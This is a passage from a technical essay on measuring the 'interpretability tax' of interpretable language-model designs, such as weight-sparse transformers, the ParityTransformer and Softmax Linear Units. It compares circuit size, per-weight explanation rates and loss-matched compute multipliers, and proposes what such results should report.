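A tax of 300 might be acceptable for a model that people can fully explain, but even a tax of 2 would be too high for one that is no easier to explain than an ordinary model. Judging a tax therefore requires measuring both interpretability and loss on the same models. Interpretability should be compared at equal loss, since a weaker model may be easier to explain only because it does less. However, interpretability has no agreed unit, and two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

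### Circuit size in weight-sparse models

In their 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues got their 16-fold reduction in circuit size from 20 simple Python tasks that they wrote by hand. Each task offers two completions, such as `.add` or `+=` after a variable that holds either a set or a string. They look for the smallest part of the model that can do each task:

1. Treat every neuron, every attention channel, and every place where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream as a node. A nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge.
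2. Train a mask that selects which nodes to keep, with a penalty for task loss and a penalty for each node kept.
3. Hold every other node at its average activation over the pretraining text.
4. Adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.
5. Count the edges, and take the geometric mean over the tasks.

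For a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, this method gave a ratio that stayed near 16 as the target loss varied. The ratio is suitable for comparing with a tax because the two models have equal predictive ability.

Counting edges favours the sparse model almost by definition, though. In a dense model, ten inputs feeding ten neurons have 100 edges, while a sparse model with the same 20 nodes might have a dozen. The reduction is still useful, because anyone tracing the circuit has to account for each connection. But some of the factor of 16 comes directly from the sparsity constraint and needn't mean the model has learned a simpler algorithm.

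A small circuit can also be hard to find. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. The quote-closing circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its main components to the rest of the network, so they think someone could have understood it without examples of the task. The bracket-counting circuit has only six channels, but these have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the description add another 1,217. They doubt anyone could trace this circuit without task examples.

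Another of their measures gives the opposite ranking. They tested whether each node in a circuit could be replaced by a switch with only two values, because a node is harder to explain if its exact strength matters. At a fixed total size, allowing more nonzero weights generally made this replacement work better, although the results were noisy. Making the weights sparser therefore raises the loss and shrinks the circuits but tends to worsen the score on this test, so whether the extra tax improves interpretability depends on the measure used.

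### Circuits that may not match the model

A circuit explains a model only if the full model computes its answer the same way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of the strictest standard, causal scrubbing, which requires a circuit to keep working when supposedly irrelevant nodes take values from other, randomly chosen texts. Their own test is easier because it holds those nodes at an average value. They argue that it is still unlikely to overstate interpretability, because pushing a model into unusual internal states should hurt its performance much more often than it helps. They also found that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damages performance on the task.

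A researcher who repeated the work in 2026, using small models trained on simple English stories, found reasons for doubt. The basic result mostly held up. Counting nodes instead of edges, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks, and on the remaining task two of the sparse models did. But the circuits often behaved differently from the models they came from:

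- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit had about 30 nodes and was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.
- In one full model, an attention head looked back from the last word to the name. In the pruned version it attended equally to every word, and the circuit got the right answer by a different route.
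- Some nodes changed their meaning. One tracked the gender of the first person in the sentence after pruning, but at the position that mattered its activation in the full model didn't depend on that person at all.
- Circuits failed on new cases that the full model handled. The task was to choose the pronoun for the first of two people, and during pruning the two always had opposite genders. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun in same-gender sentences. They had apparently learned to pick the opposite of the second person's gender.

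These results weaken the argument that unusual internal states mostly do harm. Removing a random set of nodes may usually do harm, but pruning searches a vast number of sets and can find the rare ones whose removal helps. In the discussion that followed, a researcher who extracts circuits by another method reported similar results and explained that when many nodes are removed at once, their effects can cancel in the way the task needs. The suggested remedy was to remove random or adversarially chosen subsets of the excluded nodes, so that a circuit can't rely on one particular removal.

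The final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream before the model makes its prediction, offers another shortcut. A pruned model writes less to the residual stream, so this step amplifies what remains. When the replicator held the scaling at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scaling improved performance on same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller one.

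The criticism doesn't fully apply to the original circuits. The replicator set removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that using averages might have been more faithful. One of the original circuits also correctly predicted that the full model would make mistakes on long lists, which was a demanding test. The replicator blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself. The open question for the tax is how stricter pruning would change the factor of 16. Circuits would probably grow in both kinds of model, and the ratio could rise or fall.

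### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights instead of circuits. They sample nonzero weights from the MLPs, set each one to zero in turn, and record where in a text the predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python functions as candidate descriptions of those places, for example "the current word is *import* or *from*".

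For a function to pass, restoring the weight only where the function is true must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else must undo at most 25%. The function must also be true at no more than half of all positions, which rules out functions that succeed by covering nearly everything. The "robust" rate in the table counts a weight only if its average score over ten new pieces of text reliably passes.

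| Model | Share of zeros | Passes on one new text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | about 99% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | about 98% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | none imposed | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | none imposed | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the cleanest comparison because they come from the replication and share an architecture. The sparse model's rate is about twice the dense model's on a single new text, and its robust rate is about six times as high. Readers therefore need to check which test a quoted figure refers to. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, apparently the conference abstract of the same study, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, figures that match the easier, single-text test.

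These rates can't yet be compared with a tax, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compare models of similar size without matching their losses. The absolute rates also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Switching it moved them by up to about 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the compared models stayed the same. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

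The rate is also the share of nonzero weights that pass the robust test, not the number that pass. If the two story models have the same dimensions, the dense one has about 50 times as many nonzero weights, and so roughly eight times as many that pass. The share is the better guide for someone who wants to explain the whole model, because weights that nobody can describe obstruct a full explanation.

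### What the ParityTransformer offers over an autoencoder

Mack and colleagues came closer to matching losses. They compared the features of the 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer variant with two extra training penalties to those of autoencoders trained on a dense model of almost the same loss. On SAEBench, the ParityTransformer did better than both kinds of autoencoder at sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can detect a known concept. It also showed almost no feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature fires instead. But it did worse than both on automated interpretability, which tests whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict when it fires.

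Autoencoders trained on random models can also score well on automated interpretability, which is a reason to doubt the bad result. Mack and colleagues point out that random baselines have matched trained autoencoders on sparse probing and causal editing too. The same doubt therefore applies to some of the tests on which the ParityTransformer wins.

Their editing test counts how many features someone has to change to flip a prediction, such as from "he" to "she". The ParityTransformer needed fewer changes than the autoencoders on all three tasks, although one task had only 17 to 23 usable pairs of prompts per run. When they tried to steer generated text towards a chosen concept, the ParityTransformer reached an average concept score of about 0.23, against 0.18 for the autoencoder, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 0.5 means very subtle hints. Its text also stayed more fluent as the steering got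 stronger. Steering was weak in both cases, and it was applied at every layer of the ParityTransformer but at only one layer of the dense model.

The architecture guarantees that each MLP receives only the 48 selected features and the overall size of the original activation, which the bottleneck restores. None of these scores measures that benefit. An autoencoder trained on a finished model doesn't guarantee this, because the model still uses the original activations. To get the same guarantee from a dense model, researchers would have to insert autoencoders before all 24 MLPs at once and accept the loss gap they jointly cause. That would be the fairest comparison for a tax of about 10, and the gap could be very large, judging by the damage that seven autoencoders did to Llama-3.1-8B.

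### Taxes near or below zero

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports a more interpretable design with almost no loss in performance. The design changes the MLP activation function so that strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, with a smaller gain in the largest models.

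"Softmax Linear Units" reports the tax in terms of model size, not compute. With the new activation function alone, a model performed like an ordinary one 30 to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more. If the smaller model trains on the same amount of text, this is a backward multiplier of 1.4 to 2. If the text shrinks in proportion to the model, it is about 2 to 4. With a normalization step added after the function, test loss and task scores were about the same as for ordinary models.

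The normalization step may have undone some of the benefit. The new function leaves an activation of 4 in a single neuron almost unchanged but cuts an activation of 1 in each of four neurons to a quarter. Features spread over many neurons become small, but the normalization can scale them back up for the rest of the model to use. Researchers look at the activations before this rescaling, when the spread-out features are hard to see.

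The new function multiplies each activation x by its softmax, which is eˣ divided by a sum over all the neurons. Normalization cancels that sum because all the neurons share it, so the model gives the same outputs as one that uses x · eˣ. The two versions have the same loss and the same tax, but a researcher inspecting their neurons would see different activations. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that some features may have become harder to find, but still consider the change a net gain. A tax of zero can therefore accompany a real improvement on one measure of interpretability and a hidden loss on another.

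*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) reports a compute saving rather than a tax. Schug replaced each MLP with a large pool of linear neurons, from which a gating network picks a handful for each token. At four training budgets between 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, these models predicted better than dense models trained with the same compute. But mixture-of-experts models also beat dense ones at equal compute, so a comparison with a dense model mixes the benefit of having many rarely used parameters with the interpretability tax. The better reference is an efficient model of the same kind without the interpretable features.

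One of Schug's tests comes close to that. The neurons are easier to analyse because they are linear, and giving them an ordinary nonlinear activation function raised perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1, or by 0.13 to 0.15 nats. Linearity therefore doesn't worsen performance in this design. Its benefit to interpretability is less certain, because Schug studied that in a separate four-layer model trained on children's stories. That model used similar sets of neurons for similar words, such as different names or different animals. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the larger models that showed the compute saving are equally interpretable.

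### Buying the loss back at fixed interpretability

A forward multiplier doesn't show whether the interpretable model is still as interpretable once it reaches the dense model's loss. Gao and colleagues found that longer training generally enlarges a weight-sparse model's circuits, so a team that closes the gap by training longer loses some of the interpretability it gained from sparsity.

Widening the model works better. With the number of nonzero weights held fixed, a wider model had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. But Gao and colleagues say that it remains a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the models interpretable.

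A forward multiplier for these models should therefore depend on two targets. Let C(L, S) be the least compute that gives an interpretable model a loss of at most L and an average circuit of at most S edges. Dividing by the equivalent dense compute gives

M(L, S) = C(L, S) / C*(L)

For a given loss, M stays the same or rises as the limit on circuit size gets stricter, and it is infinite if no model meets both the loss target and the size limit. The following runs are invented to show the effect.

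| Run | Compute relative to dense | Loss above dense (nats) | Average circuit (edges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 1 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Sparse model | 100 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Sparse, four times the tokens | 400 | 0 | 180 |
| Sparse, eight times the total weights | 800 | 0 | 90 |

The forward multiplier is 400 if circuits of up to 200 edges are acceptable, and 800 if they must stay below 100 edges. Quoting 400 next to the original sparse model's 100-edge circuits would combine one model's tax with another model's interpretability.

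These figures include multiplications by zero. If we counted only operations on nonzero weights, and hardware could skip the rest without overhead even in training, the wider model would take no more compute than the original sparse one, while the longer run would still take four times as much. The way compute is counted can therefore change which route takes less of it, as well as the size of the multiplier.

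Researchers can avoid choosing a single limit by reporting a frontier. For one target loss, they can plot compute against circuit size for every run that reaches it, and join the runs that no other run beats on both. The plot should include the dense model as the starting point, at a multiplier of 1. Each target loss needs its own line. For a spliced autoencoder, the equivalent plot shows the backward multiplier at several numbers of active entries, ideally with a measure of how well people or models can explain the features at each setting. If the lines for two methods cross, neither has the lower tax at every level of interpretability.

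Such a plot takes a lot of compute because it requires measuring circuit size. Gao and colleagues tuned their pruning separately for each model and task, with 256 pruning jobs each time, so covering all 20 tasks takes about 5,000 jobs per model. Even so, plotting three or four sparsity settings at one loss would be far more informative than reporting a single multiplier.

### Why the published figures don't share an axis

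The table sets out what each of the three headline figures measures.

| | GPT-4 autoencoder | Weight-sparse transformers | ParityTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 10% of pretraining compute | 100 to 1,000 times | 8 to 14 times |
| Question answered | How much predictive ability survives when one layer passes through the dictionary? | How much more compute does an equally capable sparse model need? | How much more compute does training take for about the same loss? |
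| Direction | Backward | Forward as worded, with no published curve | Backward |
| Baseline | Probably smaller models of the same family | Dense models of comparable capability, not specified | Dense model of the same size with fewer training tokens |
| Unit of compute | Pretraining compute | Undefined, almost certainly with zeros included; training and inference | Training tokens times chip time per token |
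| Scale | GPT-4 | 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.2 and 1.3 billion parameters |
| Interpretability measure | None attached to the figure | Circuit size on 20 Python tasks | Probing, absorption, automated descriptions, editing and steering |

The autoencoder and the ParityTransformer differ when both are measured the same way, though on a single axis they would seem to do about equal damage. The large ParityTransformer's gap of 0.254 nats leaves it with the loss of a dense model trained on about 19% of the compute. The autoencoder's gap on GPT-4 could be as small as 0.13 nats and still leave only 10%. So the method with the worse multiplier may have the smaller loss gap.

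Mack and colleagues call the ParityTransformer "a practical middle ground" between weight-sparse models and methods that analyse a finished model. That ordering is fair for training compute, but there is no evidence yet that the ParityTransformer also lies between the other two in interpretability, as the phrase suggests. Mack and colleagues didn't test a weight-sparse model, and the circuit-size results don't include anything like a ParityTransformer. On automated interpretability, the ParityTransformer scores below the autoencoders, so it isn't in the middle on that measure.

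The two trained-from-scratch designs also simplify different things. In the ParityTransformer, an active feature still connects to nearly every neuron in the MLP, whereas a weight-sparse model limits those connections. To test the claim, researchers could train both designs to the same loss on the same text, prune both on the same tasks with a method that resists the shortcuts found in the replication, and compare the circuits. The ParityTransformer might provide more interpretability for its compute than either alternative, or it might just suit different questions.

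### What to report

A tax should be published with enough detail for readers to redo the conversion with another curve and judge what interpretability was gained for the compute. The last column gives the listed items for the ParityTransformer variant used in most of the interpretability tests.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | Both losses in nats per token, and the training each model had | 2.831 against 2.542 after 20 billion tokens each, a gap of 0.289 |
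| Data | Text, tokenizer, context length and number of held-out tokens | Educational web pages, 25 million held-out tokens |
| Site and sparsity | Where the constraint acts and how tight it is | Before all 24 MLPs, 48 active features |
| Reference curve | The dense runs, their range of compute, and any extrapolation | Two dense runs at about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the curve's shape borrowed from published fits |
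| Direction | Backward or forward, and at what loss | Backward, at 2.83 nats |
| Compute convention | Operations or time, treatment of zeros, training or inference | Training only, adjusted for chip time on four H200s |
| Interval | Range over curves that fit about equally well, and over seeds | About 10, or up to 14 with published constants; one run per model |
| Task checks | Scores against a dense model of equal loss | 0.6 points higher on HellaSwag, 2.9 points lower on LAMBADA |
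| Interpretability | The measure, with results for the same models as the losses | Better than autoencoders on probing and absorption, worse on automated interpretability |
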